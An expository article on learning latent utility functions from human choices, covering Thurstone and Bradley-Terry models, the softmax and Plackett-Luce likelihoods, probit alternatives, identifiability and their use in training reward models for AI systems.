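# Learning a utility function from human choices: the softmax model for many alternatives and the pairwise comparison model

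## Choices, latent utility and noise

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how much people value things from the choices they make. In a typical case, a person sees four images generated from the same description and clicks on the one they like best. Using only this click and a few dozen more on other sets of four, a program has to estimate how much the person values each image and, usually, how much they would value images they have never seen.

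Each option on the screen is an *alternative*. The alternatives that appear together in one question form the *choice set*, and q is their number, so q = 4 here. Alternatives could also be four summaries of a news article or two paths for a robot arm. The program, or learner, assumes that the person assigns a number f(x) to each alternative x, with higher numbers for alternatives they value more. This number is called the *latent utility* because nobody ever observes it. It is a modelling device, and using it doesn't require believing that such numbers exist in the person's head.

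### Why collect choices and not scores

The learner could instead ask the person to score every image from 1 to 10. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores early in their work on training OpenAI's GPT-2 language model from human judgements. People found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. They report this in a footnote without figures, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with much older practice. Bradley (1982), who came to the subject through taste testing, presents comparisons in *Paired Comparisons* as a way to run experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available". For example, tasters can tell which of two samples is sweeter even though they share no unit of sweetness.

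A single choice shows which alternative a person prefers but not how strongly. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the usual interface for this limitation, since a person who watches two clips of a simulated agent can enter only "left", "right" or "equal". The left clip may be better than the right one and still be poor. The paper instead lets people enter how much better one clip is, which brings back some of the difficulty with numbers. A learner that uses only plain choices can infer strength only indirectly, from how reliably the person picks one alternative over another.

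### Noise and the random-utility idea

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two specimens on successive occasions does not always give the same answer. Different people also disagree with each other. When members of Ziegler's team chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on which text was most positive, and 46% on which summary was best. These disagreements mix real differences of taste with slips and near-ties, so one person who answered the same question twice would probably agree with themselves more often. Still, a learner that treated every choice as proof of the highest utility would soon run into contradictions.

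The standard way to allow for this is the random-utility idea. At the moment of choice, each alternative's utility receives a random disturbance, written ε:

U(x) = f(x) + ε(x)

The person then picks the alternative with the highest total U. Suppose the four images have utilities 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.0, and the disturbances on this occasion are −0.6, +0.3, +0.1 and +0.4. The totals are 1.4, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4, so the person clicks on the second image although the first has the higher utility. With other disturbances, the person could click on the first. The typical size of the disturbances is the *noise level*, written λ (lambda). When λ is zero, the person always picks the alternative with the highest utility, and as λ grows, the choices become closer to random.

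The background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics describes two views of where the disturbances come from. Psychologists have held that choice is itself random, while economists have treated each choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person or the options. Both views can lead to the same formulas, but the difference matters when interpreting λ, because a high value may mean that the person wavers or only that the learner has left out something the person cares about.

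Given a probability distribution for the noise, the learner can calculate the probability of each possible choice under any proposed set of utilities. The probability of the observed choices under those utilities is the *likelihood*. If the choices are independent given the utilities, the likelihood of a whole series is the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices.

A *prior* is a probability distribution over utility functions that describes the learner's beliefs before seeing any answers. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the *posterior*, which describes what the learner should believe after seeing the answers.

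Suppose a choice set contains one landscape and three portraits, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, equally probable at the start. A landscape lover would pick the landscape with probability 0.7 and each portrait with probability 0.1. A portrait lover would pick the landscape with probability 0.1 and each portrait with probability 0.3. If the person picks the landscape, the hypotheses have weights of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior probability that the person is a landscape lover is 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. If the person then picks a portrait from another such set, this probability falls to 0.7. It stays above zero because the noise gives landscape lovers some chance of picking a portrait.

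### A short history of the models

Thurstone's paper already contains the random-utility idea under other names. Each specimen, whether a lifted weight, a sample of handwriting or a child's drawing, produces in the observer a momentary impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the specimen with the higher impression wins. Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest of the paper's five cases, where all specimens fluctuate independently and by the same amount σ, the gap between two of them is

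S₁ − S₂ = √2 · σ · z

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed share of wins. If the first specimen wins 84% of the time, z is about 1, and the specimens lie about 1.4σ apart. The unit of measurement is thus the observer's own inconsistency. Looking back decades later, Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called this unit "frankly subjective" and noted that the law needs no physical measurement at all. Models with normal disturbances now go by the name *probit*.

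Thurstone also saw that the disturbances might not be independent. An observer in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, while a strong contrast between two specimens can push one impression up and the other down. For complicated things like handwriting, Thurstone thought it safe to set the correlation to zero. Most later models do the same, and the assumption matters more when a question has more than two alternatives.

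The best-known model for pairs has a different origin. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first described it in the late 1920s, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each alternative i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and the person picks i over j with probability

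πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The logarithm of the worth serves as the latent utility. The model can make predictions even for pairs that nobody compared, and a taste test in Bradley's survey gives an example. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product but never compared the third with the fourth. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that the third would beat the fourth with probability 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62%. A test of fit on the pairs that tasters did compare gave no reason to doubt the model, but it could not check the prediction for the missing pair.

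Bradley also describes an example in which a single set of worths misrepresents the people it is fitted to. Two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge preferred diet 1 only once in ten comparisons, and each of the other two diets seven times. The second preferred diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, which looks like near indifference even though both judges had preferences. A latent utility primarily belongs to one person, and a learner that merges answers from many people estimates some kind of average that may describe none of them.

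For pairs, it rarely matters much whether one uses Thurstone's model or Bradley and Terry's. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and Bradley found the same. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended this work to larger choice sets by proposing an axiom about how choice probabilities in a set relate to those in its subsets. The axiom is now usually discussed as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on what else is on offer. It implies that, in a set of any size, a person picks each alternative with probability proportional to its worth. This rule is the Bradley-Terry model when there are two alternatives, and the softmax likelihood when written in terms of utilities.

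*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) summarises how Luce's rule relates to Thurstone's idea: Luce's probabilities are those of a Thurstone-type model whose noise follows a double-exponential (Gumbel) distribution instead of a normal one. The economist Daniel McFadden built on this connection. His 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, published in 1974, made the model a practical tool for economists by deriving it from the assumptions that each person maximises their own utility and that tastes vary across the population.

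McFadden tested choice modelling on the BART railway, then under construction around San Francisco. As McFadden recalled in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and forecast 6.3%. In 1975 the real figure was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. The forecast was impressive, but it is weaker evidence that the model had the travellers' utilities right, because errors in the parts can cancel in the total.

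In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) defined a probability distribution over complete rankings of r objects and applied it to election votes, among other data. What is now called the Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best alternative from the full set by Luce's rule, then the best of those that remain, and so on down to the last pair.

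### Reward models and the question of set size

AI training adopted mainly the pairwise form. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores the outputs or behaviour of an AI system and serves as the system's training target. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent tries to behave as the person prefers while asking as few questions as possible. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that feedback for language models often consists of judgements between two responses to the same prompt, and that developers fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward takes the place of the latent utility. Because it is a function of the text and not a separate number for each response, it can score responses that nobody has compared.

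Ziegler and colleagues are an exception, since their labelers picked the best of four texts. They reason that a labeler has to read and understand the prompt before judging anything, so offering more options makes better use of that effort. With 5,000 such choices, they trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Four-way choices can evidently train a reward model, but pairs might have done as well for the same labeling effort.

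Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarization model on 60,000 human choices. Its summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons, although it mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A utility function inferred from choices, such as a reward model, reflects whatever drove those choices, including shortcuts, regardless of the number of alternatives.

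When a person picks one image from four, the learner finds out that the chosen image beat three others, and the person only has to read the prompt and click once. But the pick gives no direct information about the order of the three losers, and the person has more to look at. Bradley's food tasters had good reason to work with few samples at a time, since their senses tired. Using more than two alternatives also requires an extra assumption. A model for pairs only has to specify the odds between two alternatives that appear alone, whereas a model for four must also specify whether and how those odds change when two more alternatives are added. Luce assumed that they stay the same, and the softmax likelihood makes the same assumption.

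## The softmax likelihood for one choice among q alternatives

Luce's rule becomes the softmax likelihood when the worth of each alternative is exp(f(x)/λ):

P(choose xᵢ) = exp(f(xᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)/λ)

The sum runs over all q alternatives, including xᵢ. The exponential turns every utility, positive or negative, into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to search for a person's favourite alternative by showing them q alternatives at a time. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model for people who have a picture in mind and pick the closest of several generated images.

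Suppose four images, A to D, have utilities of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. At a noise level of 1, their weights are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 5.974. The probability of a click on A is 2.718/5.974, or about 0.455. The table also gives the probabilities for a lower and a higher noise level.

| Image | Utility | Probability at λ = 0.25 | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
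| A | 1 | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.299 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.276 | 0.264 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.205 |

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the weight of the best alternative shows what happens as λ approaches zero. Every other alternative contributes exp(−gap/λ) to the sum, where the gap is the best utility minus its own. Terms with a positive gap vanish as λ shrinks, so the best alternative's probability approaches one, or is split equally among any that tie for best. As λ grows, all the weights approach one and every probability approaches 1/q. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves both limits. The formula would divide by zero at λ = 0, so Astudillo and colleagues define that case as the limit. The probabilities depend only on the ratio f/λ, so multiplying λ and all the utilities by the same positive number leaves them unchanged.

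The noise level also determines how much a mistaken choice affects the learned utilities. At λ = 4, a click on D is hardly surprising. At λ = 0.25, it has a probability of 0.002, so a single careless click would count as strong evidence against these utilities. Astudillo and colleagues estimate λ along with the other parameters of their model.

### The derivation from Gumbel noise

The softmax formula follows from the random-utility idea if the disturbances are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution with scale λ:

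P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t/λ))

The density of this distribution has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side. The properties listed in Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* imply a mean of about 0.58λ and a standard deviation of about 1.28λ. The positive mean doesn't affect the choice because it raises the utility of every alternative by the same amount.

Write wⱼ for the weight exp(f(xⱼ)/λ). Suppose that the total utility of xᵢ, including its disturbance, comes out at t, and let s = exp(−t/λ), which is small when t is high. A rival xⱼ falls short of t if its disturbance is below t − f(xⱼ). According to the Gumbel formula, this happens with probability

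exp(−exp(−(t − f(xⱼ))/λ)) = exp(−wⱼ s)

Since the disturbances are independent, the probability that all the other alternatives have lower utility than the chosen one is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is a single exponential whose exponent contains the sum of the other alternatives' weights.

The last step is to average over the possible values of s. The probability that the total for xᵢ itself lies below t is exp(−wᵢ s), by the same formula. This makes s an exponentially distributed quantity with density wᵢ exp(−wᵢ s). Multiplying this density by the probability that the rivals fall short, and integrating, gives

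P(choose xᵢ) = ∫₀^∞ wᵢ exp(−s Σⱼ wⱼ) ds = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

which is the softmax formula.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof along these lines, which can be pictured as a race. Each alternative has an alarm that goes off after an exponentially distributed waiting time, and doubling an alternative's weight halves its average waiting time. The person picks the alternative whose alarm goes off first.

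Bierlaire takes another route, which shows why a favourite can lose so often in a large choice set. The highest of several independent Gumbel-disturbed utilities also has a Gumbel distribution, and the rivals together act like one alternative with utility

λ ln(sum of the rivals' weights)

For image A this is ln(1.649 + 1 + 0.607), or about 1.18. None of A's rivals has a utility above 0.5, but together they are equivalent to a single image slightly better than A, so A wins only 45.5% of the time.

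### Two alternatives, and what a third one adds

With two alternatives, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the weight of x₁ gives

P(choose x₁ over x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x₁) − f(x₂))/λ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic function of the utility difference. At λ = 1, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.622. A also receives 62.2% of the clicks that go to either A or B when all four images are on the screen, as IIA requires. Much of the work on reward models uses the same derivation. For example, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes Gumbel noise on each annotator's utilities and obtains the Bradley-Terry model for pairs of responses.

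A pairwise choice depends only on the difference between two disturbances, and Yellott showed that some distributions other than the Gumbel, although unappealing, also produce the logistic curve. Once the data include choices among three alternatives, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's rule, assuming the disturbances are independent and have a common distribution. Under that assumption, applying softmax to larger choice sets implies Gumbel noise if we take the random-utility model literally.

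Yellott also gives a reason why one might want Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses one item from a tray with ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise of this kind, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. With Gumbel noise, taking the best of ten copies shifts the distribution of each drink's noisy utility up by λ ln 10 without changing its shape. With normal noise, the best of many copies fluctuates less than a single cup, so adding copies favours the drink with the highest utility. The argument assumes that each copy has its own independent noise, which is strange for identical cups of coffee.

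### The log-likelihood and its gradient

Suppose that a person has answered n questions. In question m they saw the choice set Cₘ and picked yₘ. If the answers are independent given the utilities, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(f) = Σₘ [ f(yₘ)/λ − ln Σ_{x in Cₘ} exp(f(x)/λ) ]

The choice sets can differ in size, because the inner sum covers whatever alternatives the person saw. But the learner needs a record of every alternative in each set, including those the person didn't choose.

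Suppose the person picks A from all four images and later picks B over A. With the utilities above and λ = 1, the log-likelihood is ln 0.455 + ln 0.378, or about −1.76. If all the utilities were equal, which amounts to random guessing, it would be ln(1/4) + ln(1/2), or about −2.08. The proposed utilities therefore explain the answers better than guessing, even though they rank A above B. Guessing contributes −ln q per question, so a lower average log-likelihood on larger choice sets doesn't by itself mean a worse fit.

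To improve the utilities, the learner needs to know how the log-likelihood changes when it raises one of them slightly. Take a single question and the utility of xₖ. The term f(y)/λ rises at rate 1/λ if xₖ was the pick and doesn't change otherwise. The logarithm of the sum rises at rate pₖ/λ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of xₖ. The gradient is therefore

∂ℓ/∂f(xₖ) = (1/λ) (1 if the person picked xₖ, otherwise 0, minus pₖ)

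The gradient for each alternative is the observed pick (1 if chosen, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability. If the person picks A from the four images at λ = 1, the gradient is +0.545 for A, −0.276 for B, −0.167 for C and −0.102 for D. If the person picks D, it is +0.898 for D and −0.455 for A. An unlikely pick therefore changes the utilities more than a likely one, and the decrease for each unchosen alternative is proportional to its predicted probability.

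When every alternative has its own freely adjustable utility, the log-likelihood peaks where these differences cancel over all the questions, so the number of times the person picked each alternative equals the expected number under the model. This peak doesn't always exist. If A wins every time it appears, the log-likelihood keeps rising as A's utility grows, and the best estimate is infinite. For pairs, Fang and colleagues cite a condition from 1957 that rules this out. It requires that, however one splits the alternatives into two groups, someone has chosen at least one member of each group over a member of the other. Similar results exist for larger choice sets. A few dozen clicks on images that are new each time will rarely meet the condition, so the learner then needs a prior or some other constraint on the utilities.

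### Curvature and concavity

The curvature of the log-likelihood comes from differentiating the gradient once more. Only the predicted probabilities depend on the utilities. Raising the utility of xₖ increases its own probability at rate pₖ(1 − pₖ)/λ and reduces that of each rival xⱼ at rate pⱼpₖ/λ. Collecting these rates in a matrix, and writing p for the column of the q probabilities, gives

second derivatives of ℓ = −(1/λ²) (diag(p) − ppᵀ)

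Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities, and ppᵀ is the matrix of their pairwise products. One factor of 1/λ comes from the gradient and the other from differentiating the probabilities. In the example at λ = 1, the row of diag(p) − ppᵀ for image A is 0.248, −0.126, −0.076 and −0.046. Every row sums to zero.

A function is concave if it never curves upwards in any direction. To check this for one question, let the utilities move in a direction v, which changes that of xₖ at rate vₖ. The matrix then gives

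vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σₖ pₖvₖ² − (Σₖ pₖvₖ)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the numbers vₖ when xₖ is chosen with probability pₖ. A variance is never negative, and the Hessian of the log-likelihood is minus this matrix, so the log-likelihood is concave. The variance is zero only if all the vₖ are equal, which means that all the utilities in the choice set change by the same amount. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proves the corresponding result that the logarithm of the sum of exponentials is convex but linear in that one direction.

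A sum of concave functions is concave, so the log-likelihood of the whole dataset is concave too, whatever the sizes of the choice sets. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) gave this property as the reason efficient computer programs could estimate the model. McFadden's utilities were linear functions of measured attributes, so the log-likelihood is also concave in their coefficients. It generally isn't concave in the weights of a neural network that calculates the utilities, as in a reward model. The concavity result also assumes that λ is fixed.

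McFadden also noted that the second derivatives don't depend on the observed responses. A click on A and a click on D give different gradients, but the curvature at a given set of utilities is the same. For a pair, the curvature reduces to p(1 − p)/λ². It is largest when the two alternatives are evenly matched and close to zero when one is almost certain to be chosen, so in that case the response provides little information about the size of the utility gap.

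### Full rankings

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from successive choices, so its formula is a product of softmax probabilities. For three alternatives, with w for the weights as before, the probability of the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ is

P(x₁ > x₂ > x₃) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × w₂/(w₂ + w₃)

The last alternative is the only one left, so it contributes a factor of one. For images A, B and C at λ = 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.506 × 0.622, or about 0.315. The reverse ranking has probability 0.186 × 0.378, or about 0.070. If the person names only their top two out of six, the learner multiplies only the first two factors.

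The logarithm of the product is a sum of ordinary softmax terms, so the gradient and curvature formulas apply to each stage and the log-likelihood remains concave.

Fang and colleagues note that drawing one Gumbel disturbance for each alternative and sorting the totals gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing fresh disturbances at every stage. This is because the exponential waiting times in the race are memoryless. When the first alarm goes off, the remaining waiting times have the same distributions as they had at the start, so the contest for second place is a new race among the remaining alternatives.

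The model assumes that people rank alternatives from the top down. If they instead repeatedly removed the worst alternative, by a softmax rule with the signs of the utilities reversed, the probabilities would be slightly different. For images A, B and D, the ranking A, B, D has probability 0.400 from the top down and 0.391 from the bottom up.

### Normal noise instead of Gumbel noise

The probit model replaces the Gumbel disturbances with normal ones. Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*, derive the likelihood for a single winner among q alternatives when the disturbances are independent and have the same standard deviation σ:

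P(choose xⱼ) = ∫ N(y | f(xⱼ), σ²) ∏_{i≠j} Φ((y − f(xᵢ))/σ) dy

N is the normal density of the winner's total utility y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a rival's total is below y. As in the Gumbel derivation, we fix y, multiply the probabilities that each rival's total is below y, and average over y. But the product of several Φ terms isn't another Φ, so the integral doesn't simplify to a simple ratio.

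With two alternatives, the difference between the two normal disturbances is itself normal, so the probability of choosing x₁ is Φ((f(x₁) − f(x₂))/(√2σ)), which any statistics program can compute. With three alternatives, the chosen one must have a higher disturbed utility than each of the other two. Both comparisons involve the chosen alternative's disturbance, so they are correlated, and the probability is a volume under a two-dimensional bell curve. With q alternatives, the bell curve has q − 1 dimensions, and the volume generally has no closed formula.

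In 1976 this was a serious obstacle. McFadden considered a general probit model in which the disturbances may be correlated, and described its numerical evaluation as elementary for three alternatives, computationally demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that. If the disturbances are independent, the model needs only the one-dimensional integral above for any q, which a modern computer evaluates quickly. Correlated disturbances still cause difficulty. *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models* (2026) describes estimators that approximate the choice probabilities by simulation, and *Online Inference for Dynamic Categorical Regression* (2026) still lists these integrals as a computational challenge.

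Independent normal noise often gives choice probabilities similar to those from Gumbel noise. If the normal disturbances have the same standard deviation as Gumbel disturbances at λ = 1, the integral gives probabilities of 0.463, 0.284, 0.164 and 0.089 for the four images, compared with 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102 from softmax. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) found in simulations that its results for rankings with normal noise closely followed those with Gumbel noise. The models differ more when a choice is very surprising. If two alternatives have utilities 6λ apart, the worse one wins about once in 400 choices under softmax and about once in 2,100 under a probit model with matching variance. An occasional slip therefore changes a learner's estimates more if it uses probit.

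Softmax is thus popular largely because it is convenient, with an exact formula for any q, simple derivatives and a concave log-likelihood. These properties do not show that the noise in people's judgments follows a Gumbel distribution. Pairwise data can hardly show whether it does, because the normal and logistic models fit them almost equally well. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce’s choice rule and signal detection theory* compares softmax with a normal-noise model in memory tasks and observes that researchers seem to choose between the two more by their field's tradition than on theoretical or empirical grounds.

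There are good reasons to use normal noise in some learners. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own noise level, so that its reward model can represent responses on which people disagree, whereas the softmax formula has a single λ for all alternatives. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which selects language models for users through pairwise choices, prefers probit because it fits naturally with normally distributed utilities and, according to the paper, gives better estimates of uncertainty. The advantage is limited, because a normal prior combined with a probit likelihood doesn't give a normal posterior, and Siivola and colleagues have to approximate theirs. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the idea that choices depend on differences in reward, but learns from the data how a difference translates into a probability instead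 of assuming a logistic or normal curve.

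## What choices reveal about the level and scale of a utility

Images A to D had utilities of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 in the example above. No number of clicks could distinguish these from 101, 100.5, 100 and 99.5. Adding a constant c to every utility multiplies all the softmax weights by the same factor, which cancels:

exp((f(xᵢ) + c)/λ) / Σⱼ exp((f(xⱼ) + c)/λ) = exp(f(xᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)/λ)

As noted earlier, the probabilities also depend only on the ratio f/λ, because for any positive number a

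a f(x) / (aλ) = f(x)/λ

Heiss notes that random-utility models in general share both properties, so switching to normal noise wouldn't help. Choices can only determine differences in utility, in units of the noise level. For two alternatives in the same choice set, rearranging the softmax formula gives

(f(x₁) − f(x₂))/λ = ln( P(choose x₁) / P(choose x₂) )

A gap of one λ means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of two λ means about 7.4 to 1. The gap between A and D is three times the gap between A and B, whatever level and scale the learner uses. But a utility of zero has no special meaning, and an image with a utility of 2 isn't twice as good as one with a utility of 1.

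The learner can set the level by convention. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, make the utilities add up to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any weighted sum of the utilities to be set to zero, provided the weights don't add up to zero, so one alternative's utility can be set to zero instead. Bierlaire describes the usual convention for the scale, which amounts to setting λ = 1.

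A prior can also fix the level and scale of the utilities. A prior centred on zero makes the original utilities of the four images far more probable than the same utilities with 100 added, although both fit the clicks equally well. If the prior specifies how widely utilities usually spread, it fixes their scale, and the learner can then estimate λ.

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) fixes both the noise level and the spread of the prior. The algebra requires fixing only one of them, and fixing both adds an assumption about how consistent the person is. This assumption did little harm in the paper's simulations, where performance on seven test functions stayed similar for noise settings from a quarter of the default to four times the default.

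### Alternatives that no comparison links

Suppose a person compares two landscapes with each other and two portraits with each other, but never a landscape with a portrait. The learner could add 10 to the utilities of both portraits without changing the predicted choice in either comparison. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the general condition for ruling out such shifts with pairwise data: a chain of comparisons must connect every alternative to every other. A question with four alternatives links all four, but two such questions remain separate unless they share an alternative or other questions connect them.

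People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how a reward model's scores should compare across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry likelihood unchanged. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 2, the comparisons alone give no reason to think the poem is better.

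Preference datasets also contain very few comparisons per response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. In contrast, a public chatbot arena collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Reward models can still score every response because they are functions of the text, but this adds the assumption that texts with similar features have similar utility, even across prompts.

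Sun and colleagues suggest asking people to compare responses to different prompts, which would supply the missing links between prompts. They prove that, if rewards are normally distributed, the average difference in reward is at least as large for these pairs as for pairs from the same prompt. Larger differences are easier to judge, so more of the answers should be correct. But this assumes people can compare a poem with a recipe as reliably as they can compare two poems.

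Even when comparisons connect all the alternatives, some utility gaps are harder to estimate than others. Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network, where each comparison is a wire between two alternatives. The main term in their error bound for a utility gap grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two alternatives. Suppose a person compares A with B, B with C and C with D, ten times each. Each link has a resistance of 1/10, so the resistance from A to D is 0.3. Adding ten direct comparisons of A and D would reduce it to 0.075, which roughly halves the error.

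### How noise reveals the size of a gap

If the noise scale λ is zero, choices show only the order of the utilities. A person with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would choose exactly like a person with utilities of 1,000, 2 and 1. With noise, the share of times A beats B measures the gap between their utilities. If A wins seven times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is λ ln(7/3), or about 0.85λ. If A wins all ten, the estimate is infinite, as it is for any alternative that never loses.

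The table shows the estimated gap after ten comparisons, in units of λ. The last two columns give the most probable gap under a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1 or 2.

| Wins for A out of ten | No prior | Prior with SD 1 | Prior with SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.24 | 1.78 |
| 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 2.65 |

Doubling the spread of the prior raises the estimated gap by 0.18 after seven wins but by 1.02 after ten. When A always wins, the data give a rough lower limit for the gap, and the prior largely determines how far above that limit the estimate falls.

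In most datasets for reward models, people judge each pair once, so the winner has won every recorded comparison of that pair. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that standard training treats the recorded winner as certain to win, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite gap in utility. Conflicting answers about similar texts limit the gaps to some extent. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a prior, which guarantees that the best-fitting gap is finite.

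A learner can therefore infer more about what people want from noisy choices than from perfectly rational ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some cases softmax-noisy behaviour reveals something about a person's reward function when perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. They also simulated people acting in small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions. Given enough behaviour to observe, a learner inferred the reward better from people with moderate softmax noise than from perfectly rational people. The learner knew the noise level, which a real learner would have to assume or estimate.

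### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices between alternatives that nobody has compared by multiplying odds:

odds(A over B) = odds(A over C) × odds(C over B)

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that these predictions become sensitive to small changes in the fitted probabilities when some preferences are nearly certain. In its example, people pick A over C with probability 0.99 and C over B with probability 0.02, so the predicted probability of A over B is 0.67. If training produces 0.9801 instead of 0.99 for A over C, the prediction falls to 0.50. If it produces 0.9999, the prediction rises to 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96, but its own formula gives 0.995). The fitted values 0.9801 and 0.9999 differ by only about two percentage points, but they correspond to utility gaps between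 A and C of 3.9λ and 9.2λ.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit in any pairwise model, including probit, where the probability depends smoothly and symmetrically on the utility gap and rises from zero to one. They find a similar problem in the Plackett-Luce model but conclude that it is more robust than Bradley-Terry for rankings of three or more alternatives. They compare the models by the share of possible input probabilities at which a prediction changes more than M times as fast as an input. For M = 2, their formulas give 7.4% for Bradley-Terry and less than 4.2% for Plackett-Luce.

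This is weak evidence that rankings would make a learned utility function more reliable. The Plackett-Luce figure is for the probability of one complete ranking. Four alternatives have 24 possible rankings, so each probability is usually small and has less room to change. For the same utilities, the Plackett-Luce and pairwise comparison models also give the same probability that A ranks above B, so an error in the utility gap between A and B distorts that prediction equally in both. The theorem doesn't cover a single choice from q alternatives.

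To see whether language models show similar behaviour, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, the second was preferred to the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in that rate sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. But some large shifts occurred where the theory didn't predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest existing biases in the model and difficulties in training as possible reasons.

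Sun and colleagues recommend comparing alternatives that are close in reward, where the log-likelihood for a pair is most curved. A small error in a choice probability p produces an error in the utility gap, measured in units of λ, that is about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. The recommendation is in tension with their case for comparing responses across prompts, which relies on wide gaps in reward.

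### Whether the noise level is constant

The softmax likelihood normally uses one λ for all people and questions. Sun and colleagues list this among the implicit assumptions of reward modelling. It means that the noise must have the same distribution for every prompt, response and annotator.

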